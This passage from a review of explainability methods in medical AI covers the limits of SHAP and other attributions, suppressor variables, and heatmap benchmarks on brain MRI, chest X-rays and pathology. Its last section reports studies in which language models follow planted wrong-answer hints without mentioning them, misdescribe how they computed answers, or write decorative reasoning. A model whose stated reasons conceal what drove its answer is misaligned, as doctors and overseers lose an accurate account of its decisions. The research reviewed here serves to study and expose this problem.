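The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to take a range of values around the patient's, and some of the baseline must lie outside that range. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to follow any given curve within the range and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

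Under these assumptions, suppose a user has to decide between two accounts of the model, such as "the risk rises with lactate here" and "the risk falls with lactate here", and has only the attribution to go on. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every possible decision rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where specificity is the guaranteed chance of choosing the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The two chances therefore add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin, which ignores the attribution altogether, already achieves 0.5 and 0.5.

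In a model with a single input, completeness fixes the attribution as the patient's output minus the average output across the baseline. Suppose two models both give a risk of 0.6 at a lactate of 4 and an average risk of 0.3. Lactate gets an attribution of 0.3 in both, even if the risk is rising at 4 in one model and falling in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours and any attribution value. Raising an input with a positive attribution may therefore lower the output, and a model may still use an input whose attribution is zero.

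This result concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on the models that developers train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them clinical. They used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. Guesses based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random.

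The theorem leaves several reliable methods. For a linear model, the standard attribution methods recover the behaviour exactly, and for a very small change in the input, the gradient predicts the effect in any smooth model. For larger changes, the user can alter the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether changing an input by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. For a single input, their formula gives about five runs for a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms. A doctor who wants to know what the model would do with a lower lactate is therefore better off with a box for typing in a different value than with a SHAP chart. Ten inputs that change together, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, need roughly 20,000 runs.

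Global rankings have a separate limit when inputs are correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can reflect the model, remain stable when the developer retrains it, and put every input in order all at once. The proof is short, and they checked it with the proof assistant Lean. If two blood tests carry nearly the same information about the kidneys, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on one test, and the next run an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the other. A ranking that reflects each model therefore has to change between runs.

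Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two inputs are interchangeable. The average is stable, but it doesn't describe the particular model a hospital has installed.

### True to the model or true to the data

Defenders of attribution can reply that it is meant to describe the model, not the disease. On this view, the −0.71 for age is correct because the model does subtract age, and the doctor is wrong to read it as a fact about medicine. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI, but makes an exception for scientific discovery.

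The argument concerns how the Shapley calculation fills in missing inputs. The usual version, called interventional, uses other patients' values whether or not they fit the known inputs. The conditional version uses only values that tend to occur with the known ones. For the healthy older patient, the interventional version gives blood pressure 0.14 and age −0.71, while the conditional version gives them −0.20 and −0.37. Both pairs add up to −0.57, but blood pressure counts towards the disease in the interventional version and against it in the conditional one.

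*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes the dispute over which version is correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for managing risk. They object that the interventional one tests the model on input combinations that never occur, such as a very high weight with a very small waist, and that it can produce implausibly large attributions for correlated inputs.

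Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. The interventional version gave BMI zero credit, as a developer would want, while the conditional version gave it some because BMI is correlated with the model's inputs. That credit would mislead someone looking for inputs to remove, but it could help a regulator who suspects that a model without race as an input is using other variables as a stand-in for it. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis could also reveal this.

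In another test, on loan applications, they ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution and set the highest-ranked ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because it gives no credit to inputs the model ignores.

The conditional version was better at finding the genes that affected a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across correlated ones. However, the interventional version did about as well when used with a different linear model that spreads weight across correlated inputs. That model took seconds to fit, while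 the conditional calculation took six hours.

Being "true to the data" in this sense does not solve the suppressor problem, because the conditional version still gives age a value of −0.37. The reply that attribution should describe the model does not answer Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which is about the model itself. That reply works best for linear models, where SHAP does describe the model's behaviour, but there the user could read the weights instead.

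### Which medical purposes survive

Feature attribution remains partly useful for debugging. An input that the model never uses gets an interventional Shapley value of exactly zero, so a value that is truly non-zero proves that the model depends on that input somewhere, but not that the dependence is a fault. Suppose a chest X-ray model gives weight to a hospital's watermark. It may have learned a shortcut, because that hospital treats sicker patients, or it may be using the watermark to correct for the hospital's brighter images. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that attribution looks the same in both cases. In its experiments, models trained on images in which the watermark was unrelated to the answer did just as well on images without it.

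A developer can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the watermark is associated with the diagnosis in the training data and whether accuracy falls at a hospital that doesn't use it. Attribution is useful here because it suggests what to check. Similarly, a large attribution for sex gives a regulator a reason to check whether the model may be treating men and women differently without good reason, or may be correcting a laboratory value whose normal range differs between them.

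A doctor deciding whether to trust an alert has less chance to investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, imagined a doctor checking whether the highlighted symptoms made medical sense. Haufe and colleagues object that a good model may highlight a suppressor that makes no sense to the doctor. In the worked example, a doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject a model that is right 97% of the time.

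The reply does not work for scientific discovery, because a researcher looking for the causes of a disease needs facts about the disease. *Feature salience* warns that methods which credit suppressors will systematically produce false discoveries. In the leukaemia experiment, both rankings beat a random ordering, so attributions can help choose which genes to test next. But Chen and colleagues set up that experiment so that the genes caused the response. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the measurements, and Martin and Haufe note that suppression arises most naturally in that setting.

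Attribution is least justified as a way to choose a treatment. In the diabetes example, entering a larger breakfast into the model lowers the predicted risk. Eating a larger breakfast would also raise the glucose reading by the amount the model subtracts, so the prediction would not change, and neither would the patient's diabetes. Haufe and colleagues cite intensive care studies in which researchers used explanations to look for targets for intervention, such as medications. This use assumes that changing an input changes the patient's outcome. Even a method with the statistical association property could not support that assumption, because an input can be associated with a disease by being a symptom of it.

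### Methods that reject suppressors

Some methods do give age zero in the worked example. The best known is Pattern, which Haufe and other colleagues introduced in 2014 for linear models. It replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

$$a_j = \operatorname{Cov}(x_j, f(x)) = \sum_k \operatorname{Cov}(x_j, x_k)\, w_k$$

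For age, the sum has two terms, the covariance between age and blood pressure (about 0.506) and the variance of age (0.5), each multiplied by its weight. This gives 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5, which is zero. The model has removed the influence of age, so its output is uncorrelated with age and Pattern gives age a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues found that two other methods, based on the average output at each value of an input, also give the suppressor zero. All of these methods use the relationships between inputs in the training data, which cannot be determined from the model alone.

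One drawback of Pattern, which the worked example does not show, is that it gives a score even to an input with a weight of zero if that input is correlated with inputs the model uses, as BMI was in the mortality data. Pattern therefore shows which inputs are correlated with the prediction, and a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses should look at the weights.

Pattern works only for linear models, so Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended it to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, first uses LIME or a similar method to build a linear approximation of the model around one patient. It then computes a local version of Pattern's covariances by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the patient and measuring how each input varies with the approximation's output among them.

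Gjølbye and colleagues tried this on an artificial problem with three inputs. The answer depended on whether two hidden signals had the same sign, and neither signal was informative alone. Each of the first two inputs contained one signal plus or minus a disturbance, and the third input was the disturbance. Across 2,500 cases, LIME, a form of SHAP and the gradient gave the third input substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also gave importance to the first two inputs, so a local method can detect interactions that a global measure of single inputs would miss. It also did well on most artificial-image benchmarks.

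PatternLocal needs representative training data close to each patient whose prediction it explains. A hospital that buys a model may not have these data, privacy rules may prevent the developer from sharing them, and a patient with a rare condition may have few near neighbours. Each input must also represent the same thing in every patient. That assumption is reasonable for brain scans that software has aligned, but not for photographs of skin taken from different angles. Gjølbye and colleagues add that their method can still assign importance to the wrong inputs and that users should treat its maps as suggestive.

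Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley keeps the Shapley formula but changes how it handles the other inputs. The ordinary calculation measures how breakfast relates to diabetes among people with the same observed glucose, which creates the collider bias. cc-Shapley calculates how the two would relate if someone had set the glucose level from outside, so that it carried no information about its causes. Breakfast then gets an attribution of zero, and in the BMI example a high BMI again counts towards diabetes. Unlike Pattern, cc-Shapley can also assign importance to two gene variants that matter only in combination.

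This calculation requires knowing which variables cause which. Data alone seldom show this, and Martin and Haufe say that drawing the causal diagram often takes expert knowledge. They tested the method on real measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations were already known. The calculation also requires fitting two models for every combination of an input and a group of other inputs, which soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

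## Testing explanation methods against reference answers

Mathematical analysis of suppressor variables shows that popular attribution methods can assign importance to uninformative inputs. It does not show how well these methods work on medical images, where a network has thousands of inputs and no one can derive its behaviour by hand. Researchers can measure this by comparing explanations with a reference answer. Real scans do not come with one, so researchers either build one into the data or ask doctors to mark the region that matters. Other tests, such as deleting inputs, need no reference answer.

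### Images with a planted answer

The simplest benchmark, from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, uses images of 8 by 8 pixels that belong to one of two classes. A faint pattern in the upper-left and lower-left corners depends on the class. A second pattern, the distractor, covers the upper-left and upper-right corners and is unrelated to the class. The upper-right pixels are therefore suppressors, because a model can use them to subtract the distractor from the upper-left corner. After a linear model learned to tell the classes apart, each explanation method scored all 64 pixels.

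The benchmark measures success by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that an informative pixel gets a higher score than an uninformative one. Even when the images were clear enough for almost perfect classification, LIME and two methods based on shuffling inputs reached only about 0.6, little better than guessing. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did moderately well, while Pattern and three related methods came close to 1. LRP gave the uninformative upper-right corner more importance than the lower-left corner, which contained the signal without any distractor.

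Pattern succeeds partly because the test's reference answer is the set of pixels associated with the class, rather than the set the model uses. The two Pattern-based methods for neural networks also produced maps for single images that looked like the average map and hardly resembled the image being explained. This does no harm when the answer is in the same place in every image, but the location of tumours varies.

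Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) made the task harder in *XAI-TRIS*, using images of T-shaped and L-shaped figures against a background of random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. The figures stay in place in some versions and move and rotate in others. In one version, the class depends on whether two figures are both bright, both dark or mixed. Clark and colleagues applied 16 explanation methods to models with an average accuracy above 80%, and the results varied so much that they could not name a best method. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise, where neighbouring pixels are correlated and a model can use the background to cancel noise in the figure.

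On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which is a simple edge detector that ignores the model, beat nearly all the explanation methods, both when the figures moved and when the class depended on a combination of two figures. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the result for moving figures, because these had to be unusually prominent before the models could learn the task, which made them easy for a filter to find. They also found that two networks with similar accuracy could get explanations of very different quality, so a developer cannot infer the quality of a heatmap from the model's accuracy.

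### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2023) used a more realistic background, brain scans, in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*. They took MRI slices from 1,006 people and added three to five white spots to each, either all round or all irregular. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for such benchmarks, compares the spots to white matter hyperintensities, bright patches linked to ageing and dementia. Networks learned to tell round spots from irregular ones. To score an explanation method, Oliveira and colleagues took its highest-ranked pixels, as many as the spots covered, and calculated the fraction that lay inside the spots. For example, if the spots covered 300 pixels and 120 of the method's top 300 lay inside them, the score would be 0.4.

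Most of the networks were more than 90% accurate, but for every method the individual explanations ranged from very good to very poor. A method's good average score is therefore little help to a doctor judging the heatmap for a single scan. Many heatmaps also missed some of the spots. This may not be an error, because all the spots in an image have the same type of shape and a network could classify the image from one of them.

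The networks' earlier training also affected the quality of the explanations. Some networks had first learned to classify everyday photographs, and others had learned to tell men's brain scans from women's. Among networks of similar accuracy, every method gave better explanations for those first trained on brain scans.

Gjølbye and colleagues used the same kind of lesions to test PatternLocal, their method for rejecting suppressors. One of their error measures is how far the importance in a map would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the greatest distance in the image. When they counted the whole map, integrated gradients had an error of 0.101 and PatternLocal 0.166. When they counted only regions with an importance above 0.9, a cut-off they chose, the ranking reversed, with PatternLocal at 0.102 and integrated gradients at 0.166.

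Gjølbye and colleagues' other measure is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions. Integrated gradients had the lowest share both times, with 89% for the whole map and 54% above the cut-off, compared with 97% and 83% for PatternLocal. Even the best method therefore placed most of its importance on healthy tissue. The researchers had also tuned the adjustable methods on separate images with known lesion positions, and a hospital explaining a real diagnosis would have no such positions to tune on.

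There is good reason to doubt that scores from artificial images carry over to real ones. Oliveira and colleagues concede that the difference between round and irregular spots has no physiological basis, and they tested only one network design. Haufe and colleagues accept that no benchmark can cover every realistic situation, and think benchmarks are mainly useful for exposing failures. A method that fails on an easy case with a known answer should not be used on patients without justification. But Clark and colleagues point out that a benchmark may be too strict and lead people to reject a method that would have worked in practice.

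### Real scans with a known answer

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, established a reference answer without altering the images by changing what the network had to predict. They used MRI scans of 45,760 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

Hippocampal volume is a poor target because it varies with head size and age. A network could estimate it from the fluid-filled ventricles without using the hippocampus, and a heatmap over the ventricles would be correct. Siegel and colleagues therefore predicted hippocampal volume from measurements of other brain regions and used only the part those measurements could not predict as the target. To check that this remainder depended on the hippocampus, they removed the hippocampus from the scans, and the network's ability to predict the remainder fell almost to zero.

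They did this for several regions, and the table shows the results for eight. A method found the region if it ranked that region among the three most important. A false highlight is strong importance more than two centimetres from the region. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the scan several times and averages the resulting gradients. The LRP column gives the range over four common versions of LRP.

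| What the network predicted | Grad-CAM found the region | SmoothGrad found the region | LRP false highlights | SmoothGrad false highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
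| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

A finer grid did not solve the problem, though Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a plausible cause. When Siegel and colleagues took the map from an earlier layer of the network, which has a finer grid, the success rate for the hippocampus rose from 6% to 65%, but the rate for the caudate fell from 84% to 8%.

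The target is the raw volume minus the part shared with the rest of the brain, so the design leaves open the possibility that a network could use other regions to estimate that part and subtract it. Those regions would then be suppressors, and LRP would be right to highlight them because the network uses them. Removing the hippocampus from the scan cannot rule this out, because a suppressor predicts nothing on its own. SmoothGrad's results make it less likely. SmoothGrad averages gradients, which respond to suppressors, but it found little of importance far from most of the targets.

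When Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on ordinary photographs, the ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM scoring well and SmoothGrad doing worse. Photographs mostly show objects with sharp edges, while the informative differences in a brain scan are often faint and spread out. Grad-CAM's results on photographs would have been a poor basis for choosing it for brain MRI, and SmoothGrad's success on brain MRI may not extend to chest X-rays. The evidence for SmoothGrad also comes mainly from one network design and from anatomical measurements, although it also did best when the network predicted the total amount of white matter damage.

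### Comparing heatmaps with doctors' markings

For most real diagnoses, the nearest thing to a reference answer is a region a doctor has outlined. Researchers usually score a heatmap by dividing the area it shares with the doctor's region by the total area the two cover. Suppose a doctor marks 100 pixels, the heatmap highlights 80, and 45 are in both. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 45 = 135 pixels, so the score is 45/135, or 0.33. Another common measure, the Dice coefficient, divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas, which gives 90/180, or 0.50, here. Readers therefore need to know which measure a paper uses before they compare its scores with another paper's.

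A more lenient measure is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the hottest point of the heatmap falls inside the doctor's outline. It ignores the shape and size of the highlighted area.

The best-known study of this kind, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same images to provide the human score. All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and did better when the model was more confident. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which uses the same data to test whether language models can locate findings, treats the human score as a ceiling set by disagreement between radiologists.

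Grad-CAM still has a lower hit rate than radiologists when applied to more recent networks. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports hit rates for 520 findings from this dataset. Radiologists reached 88.8%. Grad-CAM reached 57.5% on a convolutional network, the type it was designed for, and 38.1% on a vision transformer, a newer type.

In the same paper's comparison of three hospital datasets, the heatmaps were not always worse on images from a new hospital. For the convolutional network, the hit rate was 48.7% on images from the training hospital, 54.1% on images from Stanford and 32.7% on images from Vietnam. Differences in the mix of findings may explain some of this variation, because the hit rate depended heavily on the finding. At the training hospital, it was 96.4% for an enlarged heart. The heart is large and always in roughly the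 same place, so a heatmap that was hottest near the middle of every X-ray would score well on this finding even if the network did not use the heart's size.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) addresses this problem by considering what a misplaced box would score. If a radiologist's box measures 10 by 10 pixels, a copy shifted three pixels to the side shares 70 pixels with it, out of 130 covered by either, and scores 0.54. If the box measures 4 by 4, the same shift leaves 4 shared pixels out of 28, and the score is 0.14. A good part of the score for a large finding therefore doesn't depend on precise location. The paper argues that researchers should discount the score a displaced copy would get, and do the same for the radiologists' scores.

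Even after that correction, a low score may mean either that the explanation is wrong about the model or that the model is using something outside the doctor's outline. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports a case in which a model wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung. All four explanation methods highlighted a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. Those heatmaps would have scored badly against an outline of the lung, even though they probably showed what the model was using.

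When a heatmap points outside the region a doctor marked, the heatmap may be wrong, or the model may have used a different region. One way to tell is to blank out the marked region and run the model again. If the prediction stays the same, the model did not need that region, and the heatmap may be correct. The problem is also easier with a model such as MedicalPatchNet, which scores small parts of an image separately, because its map shows the scores that produced the diagnosis. MedicalPatchNet classified most findings as well as a standard network did.

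### Heatmaps in cancer pathology

Pathologists' markings have the same weaknesses as radiologists'. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) tested Grad-CAM, its refinement Grad-CAM++, SHAP and two versions of LIME on small image patches from lymph nodes of breast cancer patients. Pathologists and trained students had marked the tumour tissue in 2,847 patches that contained cancer. On the most accurate of three networks, Grad-CAM++ had the highest average overlap with these markings, at 0.52, and Grad-CAM had the lowest, at 0.38.

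Da Silva's averages leave out the hardest cases, the patches that the network misclassified and those where the heatmap was almost blank. The scores therefore don't show how the heatmaps behave when the network is wrong, which is when a pathologist most needs a warning.

da Silva also reports that more accurate networks had heatmaps closer to the markings, with a correlation of 0.81, and takes this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned features that matter for diagnosis. The correlation covers 15 combinations of method and network, but there were only three networks and so only three levels of accuracy. Another network with a different design could easily change the result.

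The markings also limit how high a score can go, since a heatmap cannot be expected to match them better than a second pathologist would. da Silva cites agreement between annotators above 0.85, but that figure is on a different scale from the overlap score, so it does not show how much of the gap between 0.52 and 1 is due to disagreement between annotators. There is even less evidence for whole slides, which contain far more tissue than these patches. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) note that researchers widely use heatmaps to check whole-slide models and to look for new signs of disease, but have hardly investigated whether the heatmaps are valid.

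### Deleting the important inputs

Deletion tests do not use markings. da Silva replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour of the image, a few at a time, and recorded how far the predicted probability of cancer fell. For example, if the probability starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the falls are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and their average is 0.57. A higher average is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation. SHAP scored highest at 0.61, ahead of Grad-CAM++ at 0.57, so the method that best matched the pathologists did not do best on deletion.

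SHAP has an advantage in this test because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, Shapley values are also based on removing inputs. A high score shows that SHAP's estimates match the results of another way of removing inputs, but it is not independent evidence that SHAP has explained the diagnosis.

A more serious problem is that deletion rewards suppressors. Haufe and colleagues give a very simple example in which input 1 equals the outcome minus input 2, and input 2 has nothing to do with the outcome. The best model adds the two inputs together:

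$$x_1 + x_2 = (y - x_2) + x_2 = y$$

The prediction is always exactly right. Deleting input 2 leaves only *y* − *x*₂, and the noise that the model had cancelled comes back.

For example, suppose the outcome and input 2 both average zero, with variances of 1 and 4 respectively, and a deleted input is replaced with its average. The table shows the mean squared error of the original model and of the best linear model that uses only the remaining input.

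| Inputs available | Error of the original model | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 only | 4 | 0.8 |
| Input 2 only | 5 | 1 |

Always guessing zero would give an error of 1. Deleting input 2, which is unrelated to the outcome, therefore increases the error almost as much as deleting the informative input. As a result, an explanation that ranks input 2 highly will appear faithful, and one that gives it no importance because it is unrelated to the outcome will appear to have missed an important input.

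The last column matters because some researchers retrain the model after each deletion, a procedure called remove and retrain. Without retraining, a model may fail on a half-erased image only because it has never seen one. Retraining addresses this problem, but the error still rises from 0 to 0.8 when input 2 is deleted. The procedure also tests a new model, although the doctor wanted an explanation of the original.

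A developer could defend the deletion test, like attribution, by saying that it is right about the model, which does use input 2. The test can show what would happen if a sensor failed, but a doctor should not take the result as a sign that input 2 is related to the disease.

### Randomising the model and training it again

Another test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and makes the heatmap again. The network can now do no better than guess, so the heatmap should change a great deal. If it barely changes, it reflects the image more than the model. Haufe and colleagues report that heatmaps often look like the output of an edge detector. On a chest X-ray, such a heatmap might trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and a doctor could find it convincing.

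Oliveira and colleagues applied this idea in their lesion benchmark by using an untrained network, which was right 50% of the time, as a baseline. A method that scores no higher on a trained network than on the untrained one adds nothing. But passing the test proves little. Grad-CAM calculates its map from the network's weights, so changing the weights will normally change the map, yet it found the hippocampus in only 6% of Siegel and colleagues' scans.

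Researchers can also check whether an explanation is repeatable. LIME and SHAP may give different results each time they are run on the same model, because LIME relies on random variations of the input and SHAP on a sample of reference cases. da Silva used 10,000 variations per image for LIME and 200 reference images for SHAP, and still saw SHAP's maps vary between patches with similar structure. Retraining can also change the explanation, because the new model may rely on different inputs. Caraker and colleagues showed this for correlated inputs. Developers should therefore rerun the explanation on the same model before they retrain it. If the map changes only after retraining, the change may reflect a real difference between the two models.

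Nor does a repeatable explanation have to be a correct one. An edge detector gives exactly the same map every time.

### Comparing methods with one another

When there is no reference answer, researchers sometimes compare several methods and trust what they agree on. da Silva found Dice coefficients between 0.52 and 0.71 for pairs of methods, and reads the higher values as evidence that the highlighted regions influenced the network's decision. But a Dice coefficient of 0.71 means that two maps overlap on only about 55% of the area that either one covers, and 0.52 means about 35%. Some of that overlap could also be chance. Two unrelated maps that each covered a random half of the patch would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.5, so the figures mean little unless we know how much of each patch the maps covered.

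Siegel and colleagues found a case in which the methods contradicted one another. They trained a network to estimate people's age from brain scans and applied it to 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and a matched group of healthy people. Such networks often overestimate the age of patients with brain diseases, and researchers use explanations to find out which features are responsible. According to LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method), the areas around the ventricles, which are often enlarged in multiple sclerosis, raised the age estimate more in patients than in healthy people. But according to SmoothGrad, DeepLift and input × gradient, the same areas mattered less in patients.

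A neurologist could draw opposite conclusions from these maps. The first group of methods suggests that the network mistakes the disease for ageing, and the second that it has learned to discount the disease. Siegel and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start, and the methods still gave conflicting results. Haufe and colleagues warn that when explanations conflict, a company that has to justify a decision could present whichever one suits it.

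da Silva proposes showing pathologists the regions that at least two of three selected methods highlight. In the multiple sclerosis study, a rule of this kind could have supported either conclusion, because each had three methods behind it. The tests with known brain regions are a better guide. LRP and Grad-CAM did badly on them and SmoothGrad did well, so the second conclusion is more likely to be right, even though LRP and Grad-CAM are the two methods that brain researchers use most.

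## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons are its reasons

When a language model gives reasons for a diagnosis, those reasons are part of the model's output, whereas heatmaps and SHAP values come from a separate calculation on the model. Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. Recent "reasoning models" produce a long reasoning trace, which companies often hide, and a shorter response for the user.

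Both texts read like a clinical argument, and a doctor can check them against medical knowledge, but that check doesn't show whether they describe what the model computed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which researchers examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it added 36 and 59 partly by looking up what two numbers of about that size add up to. When they asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but leaves out the lookup.

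Barez and colleagues think such gaps are likely because a language model runs many calculations in parallel, while a written argument can follow only one line of reasoning at a time. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and found that 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation.

### Correct, sourced and faithful reasons

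A written reason is medically correct if it is true and supports the answer. It is sourced if a cited document, such as a guideline or the patient's record, supports it. It is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer.

Suppose a patient has a swollen calf after a long flight, and the referral letter includes the remark "probably a clot". A model answers that a clot is likely because long flights raise the risk, and cites a guideline that supports this. The reason is correct and sourced. But if the model would have answered "muscle strain" without the remark, the reason is not faithful, because it leaves out what decided the answer. "The letter suggested a clot" would have been a faithful reason, but a poor medical one. If the cited guideline had been about ankle sprains, the original reason would still have been correct, but not sourced.

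Researchers sometimes treat one of these properties as evidence of another. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models' reasons on their use of patient data and their agreement with an expert panel. These scores correlated at 0.85 with the scores for the diagnoses. A model could still reach the right diagnosis by a shortcut and then write the textbook reasons for it, so the correlation does not rule out superficial pattern-matching, although the paper concludes that it does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one whose cited clinical facts support the answer, which is closer to the meaning of "correct" in this section.

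### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to give the model a reason that the researcher knows about. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with an added sentence such as "Hint: the correct answer is option B". If the model switches to B much more often than chance would explain, the hint is a cause of the answer, and a faithful explanation has to mention it. The researcher still doesn't know what else the explanation should include.

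Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tried this with 100 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the hint pointed to a wrong option, GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while GPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did.

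How often a model mentions a misleading hint varies with the model and the type of hint. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven types of misleading hint, such as a user's suggestion or a supposed guideline. The score for mentioning the hint reached 84% for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, but was 20–30% for GPT-4o. For two hint types, the average across models was below 10%.

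The largest of these studies is *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026). The researchers added a sentence supporting a wrong option to each of 8,627 questions. The sentence was either a made-up clinical claim or a bare assertion that the option was correct. They then checked whether the response mentioned the added sentence in a subset of 1,153 questions.

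| Model | Chose the wrong option after a false claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response did not mention the claim | Response did not mention the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The last two columns include responses in which the model resisted the added sentence, and leaving out something that had no effect is not unfaithful. This explains most of the responses that did not mention the false claims, since only 2–15% of them chose the wrong option. By contrast, 61–88% of the responses that did not mention the bare assertion chose the option it asserted. For the two models with visible traces, the trace mentioned the added sentence 81–98% of the time, so the text hidden from doctors is often more complete than the text they would read.

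Real patient records can contain similar hints, such as an old misdiagnosis that staff have copied from note to note. How much a hint swayed the models depended on its stated source. A bare assertion moved GPT-5.4 towards the wrong option by 71 percentage points when Linzmayer and Elhadad attributed it to an authority, 53 when they named no source, and 4 when they attributed it to the patient.

Reasoning models also fail to mention hints when answering general questions. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a study by James Chua and Owain Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's different results suggest that the rate depends heavily on the test. The rate was higher in the medical traces than in either study, but Linzmayer and Elhadad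 counted any reference to the added sentence, even one that rejected it.

An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out a hint that influenced the model's answer. This test is narrow, though, because an explanation that mentions the hint could still be wrong in other ways.

### Altering the reasoning

A second kind of test checks whether the written reasoning affects the answer. The researcher lets the model write its reasoning, changes or deletes part of it, and has the model continue from the edited text. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on that part.

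Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered the written reasoning of 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They cut the reasoning in half, deleted a step, replaced a key term, added filler or swapped two steps. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the models the change was at most 1.6 percentage points. They also compared asking for step-by-step reasoning with asking for the answer alone in nine models, and found that the reasoning did not improve median accuracy.

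Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did. Their test may overstate how often reasoning is decorative, because the question remained in the prompt and the model could solve it again after a step was removed. A model may also have several ways to reach the same answer and use another when the researcher blocks one.

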